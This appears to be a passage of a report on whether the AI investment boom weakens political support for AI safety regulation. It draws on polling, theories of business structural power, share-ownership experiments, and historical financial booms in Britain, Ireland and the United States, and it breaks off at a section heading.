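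The Quinnipiac poll found 86 percent support for independent safety standards for AI companies, but its question mentioned no trade-off, which makes standards easy to support. Gallup's 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with technological rivalry, did include a trade-off. It asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules. About 80 percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

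Large majorities therefore choose safety even when the alternative is speed or an advantage over China. But in both questions the downside of safety is slower AI, not lower wages or a smaller retirement fund. Pollsters could measure risk tolerance only by naming a benefit and varying its size. For example, they could ask some people whether they would support strict testing if it cost their household $100 a year, and ask others about $1,000. Repeating the poll as the boom grew or shrank would show whether people's willingness to pay had changed.

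CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not end it. They were optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs. Jones's model also gives medical advances great weight, so a breakthrough drug that patients credited to AI might soften opinion more than several quarters of strong growth.

The boom may have reduced concern about AI even though concern has held steady. AI systems became much more capable between 2023 and 2026, and the news carried more reports of accidents and misuse. Without the boom, people might have become more worried. Comparing groups that benefited more from the boom with groups that benefited less would provide better evidence, but the available polls mostly compare parties, ages and countries.

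### Party, use and wealth

Liberals and conservatives have moved apart on AI risk. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 percent to 44 percent. Both groups lived through the same boom, so prosperity is unlikely to explain why only liberals became more worried. A Republican president who promotes AI is a more obvious explanation, and it fits the finding that political leaders influenced opinion on climate change more than the recession did. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Ortutay and Sanders also reported that Republicans were more likely to call economic growth a high priority for AI policy.

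Wider use of AI has not reassured the country as a whole. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of adults who had never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51 percent to 38 percent between April and November 2025. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) shows that by February 2026, roughly one in four adults used chatbots every day, yet more people expected AI to affect them negatively than positively. One reason may be that people who use AI learn about its faults as well as its benefits. Another is that someone can enjoy a chatbot and still fear what more powerful systems might do. A Utah teacher who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders regularly used AI to prepare assignments but was frustrated by the president's opposition to regulating it.

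Frequent users may still be more relaxed about AI than other people. But that would not show that using AI had changed anyone's mind, because people who like AI are more likely to use it in the first place. Differences by age are also unclear. AP-NORC found more concern about the pace of AI among people under 30 than among those over 60, while YouGov found adults under 45 somewhat more likely than older adults to call the pace about right.

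Comparisons between countries suggest that wealth and heavy AI use can go together with fear. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) described a Gallup study in which wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West." Ipsos found a similar divide in *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries. People in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Ipsos measures nervousness by asking whether people agree that "products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous." RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reported that 63 percent of American adults agreed in one poll.

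These results could support either side. People in rich countries are more nervous about AI, which fits the idea that wealth makes people more careful. But several of the Asian countries where people are excited about AI have grown quickly for decades, and people there may associate new technology with rising incomes. If so, a long period of broadly shared growth might make Americans more relaxed about AI too, even though the present boom has not. Culture, news coverage and trust in government also differ between these countries, and any of them could matter more than the economy.

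Shareholders are most likely to have noticed a personal gain from the boom, but pollsters seldom ask about share ownership in surveys on AI. Jones's model suggests that wealthy people should be more cautious than others, because an extra dollar adds little to their well-being. But they would also gain many more dollars from the boom, and they would lose the most money if a strict rule lowered AI share prices.

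## Why might governments protect a booming industry even if voters do not ask them to?

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but their government may still hesitate to regulate AI strictly because it needs companies to keep investing. A former White House adviser has publicly made a similar argument, but there is less evidence that this structural power of business has weakened AI safety rules. Studies of other industries suggest that companies get their way most often when the public is paying little attention. AI now gets a lot of attention, although the technical details of safety rules get much less.

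### The fear of losing investment

Politicians have to pay attention to what businesses want because, in a market economy, businesses make the final decisions about where to put capital (Duck of Minerva, *Behind Structural Power Lies Structuring Power*, 2016). The idea owes much to the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who developed it in his 1982 article "The Market as Prison." Lindblom's starting point, according to Farrelly's *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (2007), is that governments can offer companies inducements to invest and hire but cannot force them to. If a new rule makes investment less attractive, companies invest less, and growth slows or unemployment rises.

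Politicians drop policies that they expect to hurt the economy, even when no company threatens them. Farrelly gives the example of doubling the minimum wage overnight. Some voters might like this, but no party would do it, because politicians expect that job losses and capital flight would follow automatically.

Structural power is hard to study because, when it works perfectly, nobody proposes the rules that businesses would oppose, so there is no lobbying or vote to examine. The theory is also too easy to confirm, since almost any weak rule seems to fit it. Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, points out that earlier scholars struggled to explain why businesses so often lose political battles if governments depend on them so heavily.

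Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, used a formal model to examine the strongest version of the theory, that every government in a capitalist economy must protect the owners of capital. They found that this is false once a policy is in place, because with the right taxes and transfers a government could divide consumption between workers and owners in almost any way and private investment would continue.

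A tax that lets companies deduct their investments can leave their rate of return unchanged. Suppose a company invests $100 and receives $110 a year later. If the tax rate is 50 percent, the deduction saves the company $50, so the investment costs it $50. The company keeps $55 of the $110 after tax, which is a 10 percent return, the same as it would earn without the tax.

The result changes if the government announces the tax a year in advance. A company that invests now pays the full $100, because there is no tax yet to deduct it from, but keeps only $55 next year. It would do better to wait. Przeworski and Wallerstein found the same exception in their model, where policies that do not reduce investment once they are in force can reduce it while companies are expecting them.

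Safety rules differ from taxes. Testing and delay cost money, so a strict rule might reduce AI investment somewhat even after companies had adjusted to it. But the exception suggests that a long argument over a rule could do more damage than the rule itself. If so, a government that wanted to protect the boom should settle the rules quickly. Applying this to AI is conjecture, and companies might instead hurry to build and release models before the rule took effect.

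### A race between learning and power

An industry may also become harder to regulate as it grows. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes a race in which policymakers try to learn how to regulate AI before the industry is strong enough to stop them. Callander makes the argument in words, without equations. It rests on four assumptions:

1. Policymakers do not yet know which rules would be best.
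2. They learn about harms mostly by seeing people use the technology, so they learn faster as the industry grows.
3. The industry gains political power as it grows.
4. It uses that power to get rules that suit it, whether or not they serve the public.

Policymakers who act now may choose the wrong rules, but if they wait until they know the right ones, the industry may be able to block them. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which waiting leaves society exposed to harm. Callander adds that waiting could also make regulation impossible to pass.

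Suppose, for illustration, that AI's harms become clear when the industry's annual revenue reaches $500 billion, but the industry can block new rules once its revenue reaches $300 billion. Policymakers would then learn of the harms too late to pass rules. If the harms became clear at $200 billion, policymakers could act in time. Slower growth alone would not change either outcome, because it would delay both policymakers' learning and the industry's political power. It would help only if policymakers also learned from work that takes time but does not require a large industry, such as research.

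An investment boom could make it harder for policymakers to regulate an industry before it gains political influence, because investors pay for growth before it happens. AI companies became very valuable while most firms still used AI little or not at all, so the industry had money to spend on politics before society had much experience with its products. Callander finds a similar pattern in the cryptocurrency industry, which used the high market value of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

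But money is only one source of political power. Callander also lists how many votes an industry and its suppliers can deliver, whether those votes are in places that matter under the electoral system, and how sympathetic the public is. The AI industry has plenty of money, but it employs few people for its size, the public is wary of it, and data centers have made it unpopular in many towns. It should therefore have less political power than its share of the economy suggests.

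Policymakers would be more likely to win if researchers could discover the harms in a laboratory, because a government could then hold the industry back until it knew what rules to write. Callander thinks laboratory learning is limited, especially about a technology's effects on society. But a developer can test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon before anyone outside the company uses it. The second assumption is therefore weaker for frontier safety than for job losses.

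Callander suggests two other ways to change the outcome. The first is to give an independent agency authority over AI early. Most bills in the US Senate need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so an industry that later wanted to weaken the agency would need more than a simple majority. The industry might still win over the agency, which is why Callander thinks a new agency devoted to AI may be safer than an old one. The second is to keep the parts of the industry with the most money separate from the parts with the most jobs and the best public image, so that no company has everything it needs to dominate politics.

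Competition among AI companies could help too, because rivals that lobby against one another may reveal what they know about the risks. But Callander also cites earlier work with Li that found competition makes it harder for policymakers to get this information, because the companies hope to profit from the technology.

A powerful industry may prefer strict rules to weak ones. Callander expects the first companies in a market to lobby for technical standards that favor their approach and hold back later rivals. A strict law could therefore be a victory for the largest AI companies, especially if only they could afford to comply.

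So far, the industry's growth has not made regulation impossible. AI companies were richer than ever in 2026, yet the Trump administration moved away from its minimal approach to regulation. This does not refute Callander's argument, because the rules might have been stricter still if the industry had been smaller.

### David Sacks and the fear of a recession

In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, said that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession, according to Asianet Newsable. "We can't afford to go backwards," he added. He cited a newspaper report that AI investment accounted for nearly half of US GDP in the first half of the year, which must have meant nearly half of GDP growth.

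Some people thought Sacks was hinting that the government would rescue AI companies if they got into trouble. He replied the next day that he opposed a bailout and did not think one was needed. The misunderstanding was natural, because a country whose economy depends on AI investment has as much reason to rescue the industry as to regulate it lightly, though Sacks supported only light regulation.

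By May 2026 Sacks was making a stronger claim. Bove quotes him as saying that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy." In a meeting with lawmakers and technology executives near the end of his time as adviser, he had also criticized efforts to slow AI, saying they would damage growth.

Economists' estimates fit the November warning better than the May claim. Furman and Capital Economics both expect the end of the boom to slow growth without causing a recession, though a market panic could do more damage. Most safety bills also would not stop AI progress, because a company that has to test a model or report an accident can still build data centers.

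Sacks also said, "Polls may show that AI is not popular, but economic growth is." This implies that politicians should deliver the growth voters will reward, whatever those voters tell pollsters about AI. An official who follows this advice is trying to win votes even though voters have not asked for weak rules, so it is hard to separate the structural power of business from economic voting. Public statements are also weak evidence of motives, since officials who dislike regulation for other reasons could make the same argument about growth.

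### Turning voters into shareholders

An industry might also win support by selling shares to the public. Shareholders may oppose rules that would lower the value of their investments, or they may start to see politics as investors do. Several studies have found evidence of the second effect.

In *Valuing Peace* (2018), Jha and Shayo ran an experiment with 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters before the 2015 election. They randomly gave some of them $50 or $100 in Israeli or Palestinian financial assets, or vouchers to buy shares, and encouraged them to trade weekly for up to seven weeks. They asked about politics in separate surveys, which participants did not connect with the investments. Those who received assets were 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to vote for left-wing parties, which wanted to restart peace talks. In the control group, 25 percent voted for those parties.

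The effect was at least as strong among participants whose investments had already ended by election day. This suggests that participants were not just protecting their own money, although progress toward peace tends to raise share prices in the region. Jha and Shayo concluded that trading had made people more aware of what conflict costs the economy. The change in voting intentions was still there a year later.

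*How financial markets shape social values and political views* (Margalit and Shayo, 2021) describes an experiment that gave 1,560 adults in England £50 to invest over six weeks. Some traded real shares, some traded shares with pretend money, and others invested in assets tied to the results of American baseball teams. People who traded real shares with real money moved to the right on issues such as inequality and personal responsibility, by 11 to 14 percent of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. They also became less supportive of market regulation. Their investment returns made little difference. Margalit and Shayo ruled out a deep change in risk tolerance, so owning shares may make people friendlier to business without making them more willing to accept danger.

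Evidence from Finland suggests that share ownership can affect real elections on a larger scale. In the 1990s, three regional telephone companies owned by their customers became listed companies. *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* (Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila, 2016) found that the vote share of right-of-center parties then rose by 1.7 to 2.7 percentage points in the affected areas. According to a 2013 version of the study, about 120,000 people became shareholders for the first time, although they owned the same businesses as before. It calculated that a one-point cut in the tax rate would have gained a typical new shareholder only about 60 cents a year, so self-interest is unlikely to explain the change.

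Unlike these studies, *Investor Behavior and the Benefits of Direct Stock Ownership* (Bernard, Cade and Hodge, 2018) tested whether shareholders oppose rules that would hurt their own company. Graduate business students received $20 of stock in either Starbucks or one of three other companies. Several months later, they said how likely they were to vote for a $15 minimum wage, which would probably reduce Starbucks' profits. On average, the Starbucks shareholders were no more opposed than the others. However, they said they would feel more uncomfortable voting for a measure that hurt the company, and there were weak signs that owning the stock increased opposition among older students and US nationals, who are more likely to vote on American issues.

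Large AI share offerings could make some Americans more skeptical of regulation, but probably not many. More than half of US households already own stock, so the offerings would create far fewer new investors, relative to the population, than the Finnish conversions did in the towns they affected. Many people would own AI shares through retirement funds and never trade them. If offerings turned 5 percent of voters into first-time investors, and each became 5 percentage points more likely to support a party that favored light rules, that party would gain a quarter of a percentage point.

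Share ownership might increase support for safety rules. The Israeli investors became more willing to make concessions for peace because they saw conflict as a threat to the whole economy. People who own AI shares might see a serious AI accident as a similar threat, especially if they expected it to wipe out their investment. This is speculation, but it follows from the same evidence as the claim that shareholders will defend the industry.

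### Lobbying

Structural power does not always protect companies, so they may still need to lobby. Fairfield (2015), in *Structural power in comparative political economy*, argues that businesses can win with either structural power or deliberate political action such as lobbying, but win more often and more completely with both. If so, a boom would make the AI industry's lobbyists more effective, because officials would already be worried about losing investment.

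*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) examined the rules for company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and concluded that managers usually got the rules they wanted. It attributed their success to skilled lobbying and the deference of legislators, and found campaign donations much less important. In the Netherlands, managers dominated an official committee on corporate governance. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a summary of the book, the committee helped them achieve their main aim, which was to keep their companies' defenses against hostile takeovers.

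AI companies are well placed to use the same methods. They know more about their models than any regulator does, and a committee that sets safety standards will need people who understand the technology. Their political influence might also depend on who owns their stock. *Investing in influence*, by Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, found that after an investor buys a large stake in a company, the company's political donations become more like the investor's. As AI companies make up more of the stock market, large funds will own more of them, so the companies' donations may come to reflect the funds' political preferences as well as their own.

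It is much harder to show that lobbying has changed AI rules. Spending totals measure only effort, and an industry might spend heavily because it is winning or because it is losing. Election results also help little if Culpepper is right that donations matter less than lobbying. Better evidence would come from comparing drafts of a safety bill with companies' written comments to see which requested changes appeared in the final law.

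### Competition with China

Competition with China gives officials another reason to protect AI companies. If strict rules slowed American developers, the United States might lose its technological lead as well as some growth. Officials fear these companies falling behind more than they fear them leaving, because moving to China would be difficult.

President Trump seems to give the rivalry with China more weight than the public does, which is reasonable evidence that it influences policy without much pressure from voters. Whether safety rules would help China catch up is more speculative. It depends on how long the rules delay a typical model, how far ahead American companies are, and whether China adopts similar rules.

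Rivalry with China does not always help the industry. Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, even though this costs American chipmakers sales. This suggests that officials care about more than keeping the boom going. National security can also justify stricter rules at home, since a model that could help an enemy carry out a cyberattack is dangerous whichever country built it.

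### Dependence on AI spending

The more a country's growth depends on one industry, the more reason its government has to protect it. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) discusses research by Dorothee Bohle and Aidan Regan on Ireland and Hungary, which built their economies around foreign investment. Ireland attracted American technology companies, and Hungary attracted German carmakers. The bargains between these companies and the state lasted for decades, even as different parties came to power. If the United States became as dependent on AI, its treatment of the industry might change little when a new government took office.

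But the technology companies also relied on Ireland's low taxes and on its government to defend them in the European Union. AI companies similarly need the US government to approve power lines and to protect their technology from theft, so officials have something to bargain with.

In Hungary, size did not protect every foreign company. After the financial crisis, the government imposed heavy taxes on foreign banks and tried to return the sector to Hungarian ownership, while continuing to treat carmakers favorably. Culpepper concludes that structural power belongs to the specific companies that a country's growth depends on. In the United States, those might be the companies that build data centers, so an AI developer that rents its computing power could have less protection.

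AI spending may give companies more influence than its size suggests, because it adds to growth only while it keeps rising. Companies cannot easily move a finished data center, but they can cancel one planned for next year. An official who wants strong growth before an election therefore depends on investment plans that companies can still change.

A company's threat to invest elsewhere is weaker against some rules than others. If a state taxes data centers, a developer can build in another state. But if a country requires safety tests for every model sold there, the developer gains little by moving, since it must still pass the tests to reach those customers. Companies could withhold their models, but giving up a market as large as the United States would be very expensive.

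California was among the first to pass a frontier AI law, even though most of the leading US developers have their headquarters there and the state has a great deal to lose if they leave. This counts against the idea that officials who depend on the industry cannot regulate it. But the law requires transparency and incident reports, which cost companies much less than approval before release would. Fear of losing the industry could have led legislators to choose these milder requirements.

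### What happens when people pay attention

In *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), the closing chapter of his book on takeovers, Culpepper states his main finding: "business power goes down as political salience goes up." Takeover rules seldom interest voters, so politicians gain little by challenging managers over them. Executive pay, by contrast, makes people angry, and an expert committee cannot easily settle it in private. Fairfield likewise found that elections, and especially popular protest, can counteract business power.

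Businesses can also become divided when an issue becomes prominent. After the financial crisis, the British government decided to impose tough reforms on large banks. Culpepper describes how, once the banks realized they could not stop the reforms, each fought for changes that suited its own structure. AI companies' interests differ too. A developer with a large safety team might accept a testing rule that would burden its smaller rivals.

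Business can win even when the public is paying attention. Swiss companies lost popular votes on executive pay and immigration, but they helped defeat an inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small and medium-sized businesses. Newspapers repeated the claim, and public opinion moved against the tax. AI companies could similarly argue that safety rules would destroy startups or reduce people's retirement savings. Culpepper also worries that public attention is less effective when people follow entirely different news sources, because they may not hear about the same issues.

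The AI industry's structural power should be weakest on issues the public already notices, such as data centers, electricity bills and layoffs, and the local votes of 2026 fit this prediction. Few voters will follow an argument over how much computing power should bring a model under the law, or what counts as a reportable incident. A legislature could therefore pass a popular AI safety law and still let the companies write the definitions that decide which models it covers.

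## Did financial booms weaken the supervision of banks and markets?

In most of the best-known financial booms, governments loosened the rules on banks and markets or enforced them less firmly, then tightened them after the crash. Growth was only one reason supervision weakened. Before 2008, officials in Britain, Ireland and the United States also trusted markets to correct themselves, wanted to attract business from abroad, and listened to the banks. Growth seems to have mattered most in Ireland, where it hid bad loans and raised tax revenue. There is little evidence that letting these booms run made governments in rich countries more popular.

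### Ten booms that ended badly

Dagher (2018), in *Regulatory Cycles*, compared ten famous booms, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the American, Irish and Spanish housing booms of the 2000s. Dagher, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, drew on existing research and judged that policy was pro-cyclical in nearly every case, meaning that it encouraged lending and rising prices during the boom and restrained them during the bust. Governments relaxed rules, supervised less closely and ignored warnings, often while subsidizing the lending that drove the boom. After the crash they passed new laws and usually created new supervisory bodies. Sweden fit the pattern least well. It lifted old restrictions on its banks before its crisis in the early 1990s, but its supervision did not weaken.

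Legislatures repealed some restrictions from earlier financial crises during later booms. Britain's Bubble Act of 1720 restricted the formation of companies until Parliament repealed it in 1825, near the peak of a boom. The US Congress passed the Glass-Steagall Act in 1933 to separate ordinary banking from dealing in securities and repealed its main restrictions in 1999, a few months before technology shares peaked.

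Dagher's comparison cannot show how often booms weaken supervision, because all ten booms in it ended in a crash. Governments may loosen rules just as often in ordinary years, or in booms that end without a crash. Historians who study a crash also look for the mistakes that led to it. And in almost every case, some deregulation came before the boom, so looser rules may have caused the growth rather than resulted from it.

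Staffing and budgets are only a limited guide to whether booms weakened supervision. Staffing at US financial regulators fell through the 1990s and by the mid-2000s was back to its mid-1980s level. The budget of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, stopped growing in real terms while share prices soared in the late 1990s, then rose sharply after the crash. But staffing fell partly because a large cleanup of failed savings banks had ended. In Ireland, supervision was weak even though spending on central bank staff rose throughout the boom.

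### Popular governments and banking crises

Herrera, Ordoñez and Trebesch (2019) avoided some of these problems in *Political Booms, Financial Crises* by including years without a crisis. Their sample covers 62 countries and 57 banking crises between 1984 and 2010. They measured each government's political strength with a commercial index from 0 to 12 that combines the government's unity, control of the legislature and public support. Changes in the index followed changes in opinion polls fairly closely in the 30 countries where they could compare the two.

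In emerging economies, banking crises were more likely after governments had grown stronger. If the index of political strength rose by about 1.1 points in each of three years, the predicted chance of a crisis increased from 3.9 percent to 8.2 percent, even after allowing for growth in lending. A model that used both lending and political strength identified 31 of 49 crises, but it also gave 228 false alarms.

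In advanced economies, political strength did not predict crises. Before the most severe crises, the index of political strength rose by an average of 54 percent in emerging economies and fell by 22 percent in advanced ones. Polls from the United States, Britain, Ireland and Spain also showed no surge in approval before the crises of 2007 and 2008.

Herrera and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which the government can tell whether a boom comes from real improvements or from speculation, but voters cannot. A government that restrains a boom signals that the boom is probably unhealthy, which makes voters doubt its competence, because competent governments produce healthy booms more often. Suppose that half of all governments are competent, and that these produce a healthy boom 80 percent of the time, while the others do so 40 percent of the time. If voters expect every government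 to restrain an unhealthy boom, they will lower their estimate of the chance that a government is competent from 50 percent to 25 percent when it restrains a boom, and raise it to 67 percent when it leaves the boom alone. A less competent government with an unhealthy boom therefore has a reason to leave it alone and hope that it ends well.

Governments are most tempted to leave a boom alone where voters are unsure what to think of them. Approval ratings varied much more in emerging economies, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points compared with 13 in advanced ones. American voters have mostly made up their minds about each party, so a US president should gain less by leaving a boom alone. Brender and Drazen similarly found that growth helped leaders win reelection only in developing countries and new democracies.

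The model is harder to test than the prediction, because researchers cannot easily observe the rules a government chose not to write. But Herrera and colleagues found that emerging economies regulated less during lending booms that ended in a crisis than during booms that did not. They found the reverse in advanced economies, and that is hard to reconcile with the rich-country cases in Dagher's study.

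### Why good times might loosen the rules

Even an honest government that knows no more than its voters might loosen rules in a boom. Suppose a rule costs the economy $10 billion a year and halves the chance of a crisis that would cost $1 trillion. If people think the chance of a crisis without the rule is 4 percent a year, the rule seems to save $20 billion a year on average and is worth keeping. After a long calm, they may put the chance at 1 percent. The rule then seems to save only $5 billion a year, and repealing it looks sensible even if the real danger hasn't changed. Dagher calls this the sentiment hypothesis. In US surveys, confidence in banks peaked near the height of both the dot-com and housing booms and fell steeply after the banking crises.

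Another explanation is that voters may learn about financial rules only after a crisis and then lose interest, which leaves the industry to shape the details. We would expect this from Culpepper's finding that business power falls as an issue becomes more prominent.

Politicians may also loosen rules to appear competent. *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) presents a model in which competent politicians take risks with regulation to distinguish themselves from incompetent ones. In the model, competition for votes makes rules looser in booms, and stricter in busts, than they should be.

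In *Political Bubbles*, the political scientists McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2012) give less weight to the boom itself. They argue that every financial crisis has a "political bubble" behind it, a set of policy biases that encourage risky behavior when government should be restraining it. The biases come from beliefs, institutions and interests, which McCarty's interviewer in Chicago Policy Review's *The Great Recession Five Years Later* summarized as rigid ideology, ineffective institutions and special interests. All of these can exist without a boom, so researchers have to work out what growth added in each case they study.

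### Britain's light touch

The Royal Bank of Scotland failed in October 2008, and the British government put £45.5 billion into it to prevent a collapse. In 2011 the regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), published *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland*, which covered the FSA's own mistakes. The report quotes ministers who had pressed the FSA to go easy on the industry. In May 2005 Gordon Brown, then in charge of the Treasury, promised a new model of regulation with "not just a light touch but a limited touch." Two days later Prime Minister Tony Blair said he was concerned that heavy-handed supervision was holding back business. The FSA's chairman wrote to reassure him, pointing out that the team supervising HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, had only six people.

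The FSA relied heavily on what bank executives told it. Firms that cooperated and seemed well run could earn a "regulatory dividend," which might mean fewer inspections or lower capital requirements. RBS received one in 2006 and another in 2007. The FSA did not rate any of Britain's largest banks as "high" risk until May 2008, months after the run on the British bank Northern Rock. Between January 2006 and July 2007, the FSA's board discussed 61 major topics, only one of which concerned the soundness of banks.

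Parliament had made the FSA responsible for both how firms treated their customers and whether they were financially sound. Its board spent much of its time on the treatment of customers, because earlier scandals over pensions and mortgages had made this seem more urgent. A regulator responsible for both everyday complaints about AI and the risk of a catastrophe could also come to focus on the complaints, since they would arrive every week.

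Much of this failure was honest error, so ministers do not deserve all the blame. Regulators around the world had agreed on the rules for bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and believed them to be sophisticated. Under the stricter definition adopted after the crisis, RBS's main capital ratio at the end of 2007 would have been about 2 percent. A similar bank now needs 9.5 percent in normal conditions. Other countries made the same mistake, so British politics alone cannot explain it.

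The FSA also had an interest in sharing the blame. It argued that if its leaders had proposed tougher supervision before the summer of 2007, critics would almost certainly have accused them of harming London's competitiveness. Euromoney's *FSA exonerates RBS executives and itself* was skeptical of this defense, which held that the staff had merely carried out a bad system well. The speeches and the letter are better evidence of pressure than the FSA's later opinion, because they date from the time, but they don't show that the pressure changed any particular decision. According to the BBC's *Abdication at the Royal Bank*, the FSA had concluded in 2003 that its rules on liquidity, a bank's ability to pay what it owes on time, were inadequate. In 2004, before any of the speeches it later quoted, it decided not to make reform a priority.

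Without the boom, ministers would probably still have wanted light supervision. Their main argument was that London had to compete with other financial centers, which a government can also believe in bad times. In 2023, after more than a decade of weak growth, Parliament gave Britain's financial regulators a new secondary objective of supporting growth and international competitiveness. The boom probably weakened supervision mainly by making the banks look safe. In a weaker economy, RBS would have found it harder to grow so fast, and some of its bad loans would have come to light sooner.

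### Ireland's property boom

Ireland's boom was larger relative to its economy, and the government depended on it more directly. House prices rose by about 190 percent after inflation between 1996 and 2006, compared with 60 percent in the United States. At the peak, home building produced about 15 percent of national income, roughly three times the usual share in rich countries. *Tuarascáil ón gComhchoiste Fiosrúcháin* (2016), the report of an Irish parliamentary inquiry, found that the government had made long-term spending commitments based on tax revenue from construction and property sales. Those commitments remained after the market crashed and the revenue disappeared.

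Officials were therefore under pressure to keep the boom going. Dagher describes internal reports at the Department of Finance that warned about housing but led to almost no action, because the minister was under considerable political pressure to leave tax breaks alone. Before the 2007 election, parties were still promising to cut the tax on house purchases.

Honohan, Donovan and colleagues (2010) investigated the supervisors for the finance minister in *The Irish Banking Crisis*. Patrick Honohan was governor of the central bank but had taken over only after the crash. The investigators called the supervisors "timid" and "excessively deferential," according to RTÉ's *Honohan finds 'comprehensive failure' by banks*. They also rejected the excuse that foreign events had ruined healthy banks. According to The Irish Times' *Main points of Honohan report*, two lenders, Anglo Irish Bank and Irish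 Nationwide, were heading for insolvency before the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008.

The supervisors seem to have sincerely misjudged the size of the danger. The Irish Times' *Regulators showed 'unduly deferential approach' to banks* reported that their documents contained no forecast of loan losses large enough to threaten several banks, even in late 2008. But the Commission of Investigation into the Banking Sector in Ireland's *Misjudging Risk* (2011), often called the Nyberg report, found that the regulator was clearly aware of many problems at Anglo and Irish Nationwide. The regulator raised both banks' minimum capital, and in 2006 it increased the capital that all banks had to hold against certain property loans. These steps were too small to discourage lending that looked enormously profitable.

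The commission attributed much of the failure to "groupthink," the tendency of people in an organization to stop questioning a shared view. Almost everyone expected a "soft landing," in which prices would level off gently. Several people told the commission that they might have lost their jobs or reputations if they had consistently opposed the boom. This testimony helps explain why so many banks and public bodies made the same mistake at once, although people who kept quiet had an interest in giving it.

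Industry pressure also weakened supervision. A 2004 law allowed the regulator to make bank directors sign an annual statement that their bank had met its legal obligations, but the regulator never used this power. Dagher says industry resistance was influential, while Browne, in *Cowen put competitiveness before compliance for banks*, blames the finance minister, Brian Cowen, for worrying more about competitiveness than compliance.

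Growth probably mattered more in Ireland than in Britain because it kept losses from appearing. Suppose a bank lends €300,000 against a house worth the same amount, as Irish banks increasingly did. If prices rise by 10 percent a year for two years, the house is worth €363,000, and a borrower who can't pay can sell it and clear the debt. The bank loses nothing, and the loan looks safe to its supervisor. If prices had stayed flat, the same borrower's default would have cost the bank money and given the supervisor evidence to act on. The government would also have had less property revenue to protect. Supervisors might have been just as deferential, but the problem would have been smaller and more obvious.

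This effect should be weaker for frontier AI, because rising share prices do not make a dangerous capability harder to detect when a developer tests for it. A long period without accidents could still reassure officials more than it should.

### Derivatives and subprime loans in the United States

In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who headed the agency that regulates futures trading, asked the public whether the agency should change its rules on over-the-counter derivatives. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, and over-the-counter derivatives are traded privately between two parties instead of on an exchange. Although Born had proposed no new rules, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC Chairman Arthur Levitt all objected. Rubin argued that her agency's oversight would create uncertainty about trillions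 of dollars of transactions.

In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with huge derivatives positions, came so close to failing that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for other firms to rescue it. Congress nevertheless barred Born's agency for several months from making new rules on these derivatives. Born left in 1999, and the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000 exempted most over-the-counter derivatives between large traders from the agency's requirements. The market grew rapidly, and after 2008 many economists said the act had helped cause the financial crisis.

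Ideology explains this case better than the boom does. Greenspan had long believed that sophisticated traders would police one another, and in 2008 he admitted to Congress that he had been wrong. Leaders of both parties shared his view in 2000. Banks lobbied for the act, and they reasonably worried that a court might class existing contracts as illegal futures and refuse to enforce them. The economy was still growing when the act passed, but the Nasdaq index had already lost more than half its value since March. If enthusiasm for rising markets had been the main cause, support for the act should have weakened by then. Congress would probably have passed something similar in a slower economy, unless derivatives had already caused a visible disaster.

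Growth mattered more with subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit records. The economists Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Francesco Trebbi studied more than 700 votes in the House of Representatives between 1993 and 2007 related to affordable housing, home ownership or subprime lending. From 2002 to 2007, the mortgage industry increasingly directed its campaign contributions to members whose districts had many subprime borrowers. Over the same years, both the contributions and the share of subprime borrowers in a district increasingly predicted how its member voted on housing bills. This suggests that politicians responded to borrowers as well as lenders, though contributions may also go to members who already agree with the industry.

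Federal agencies also protected lenders from state regulation. In 2004 the regulator of national banks ruled that state laws against predatory lending did not apply to those banks. This is an example of preemption, in which federal rules override state ones. A 2005 bill in Congress to prevent abusive loans never came to a vote.

The federal government had encouraged home ownership long before the boom. In 1992 Congress required Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, to devote a share of their purchases to affordable housing. The target rose from 30 percent to 55 percent by 2007. Politicians would have supported home ownership without the boom, but rapid growth in lending and house prices gave lenders more to spend on campaigns and made more voters dependent on easy credit. The AI boom has not created a comparable group of voters. Many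 people enjoy chatbots, but few would suffer a loss as serious as losing a home if developers had to test their models more carefully.

### What governments do after a crash

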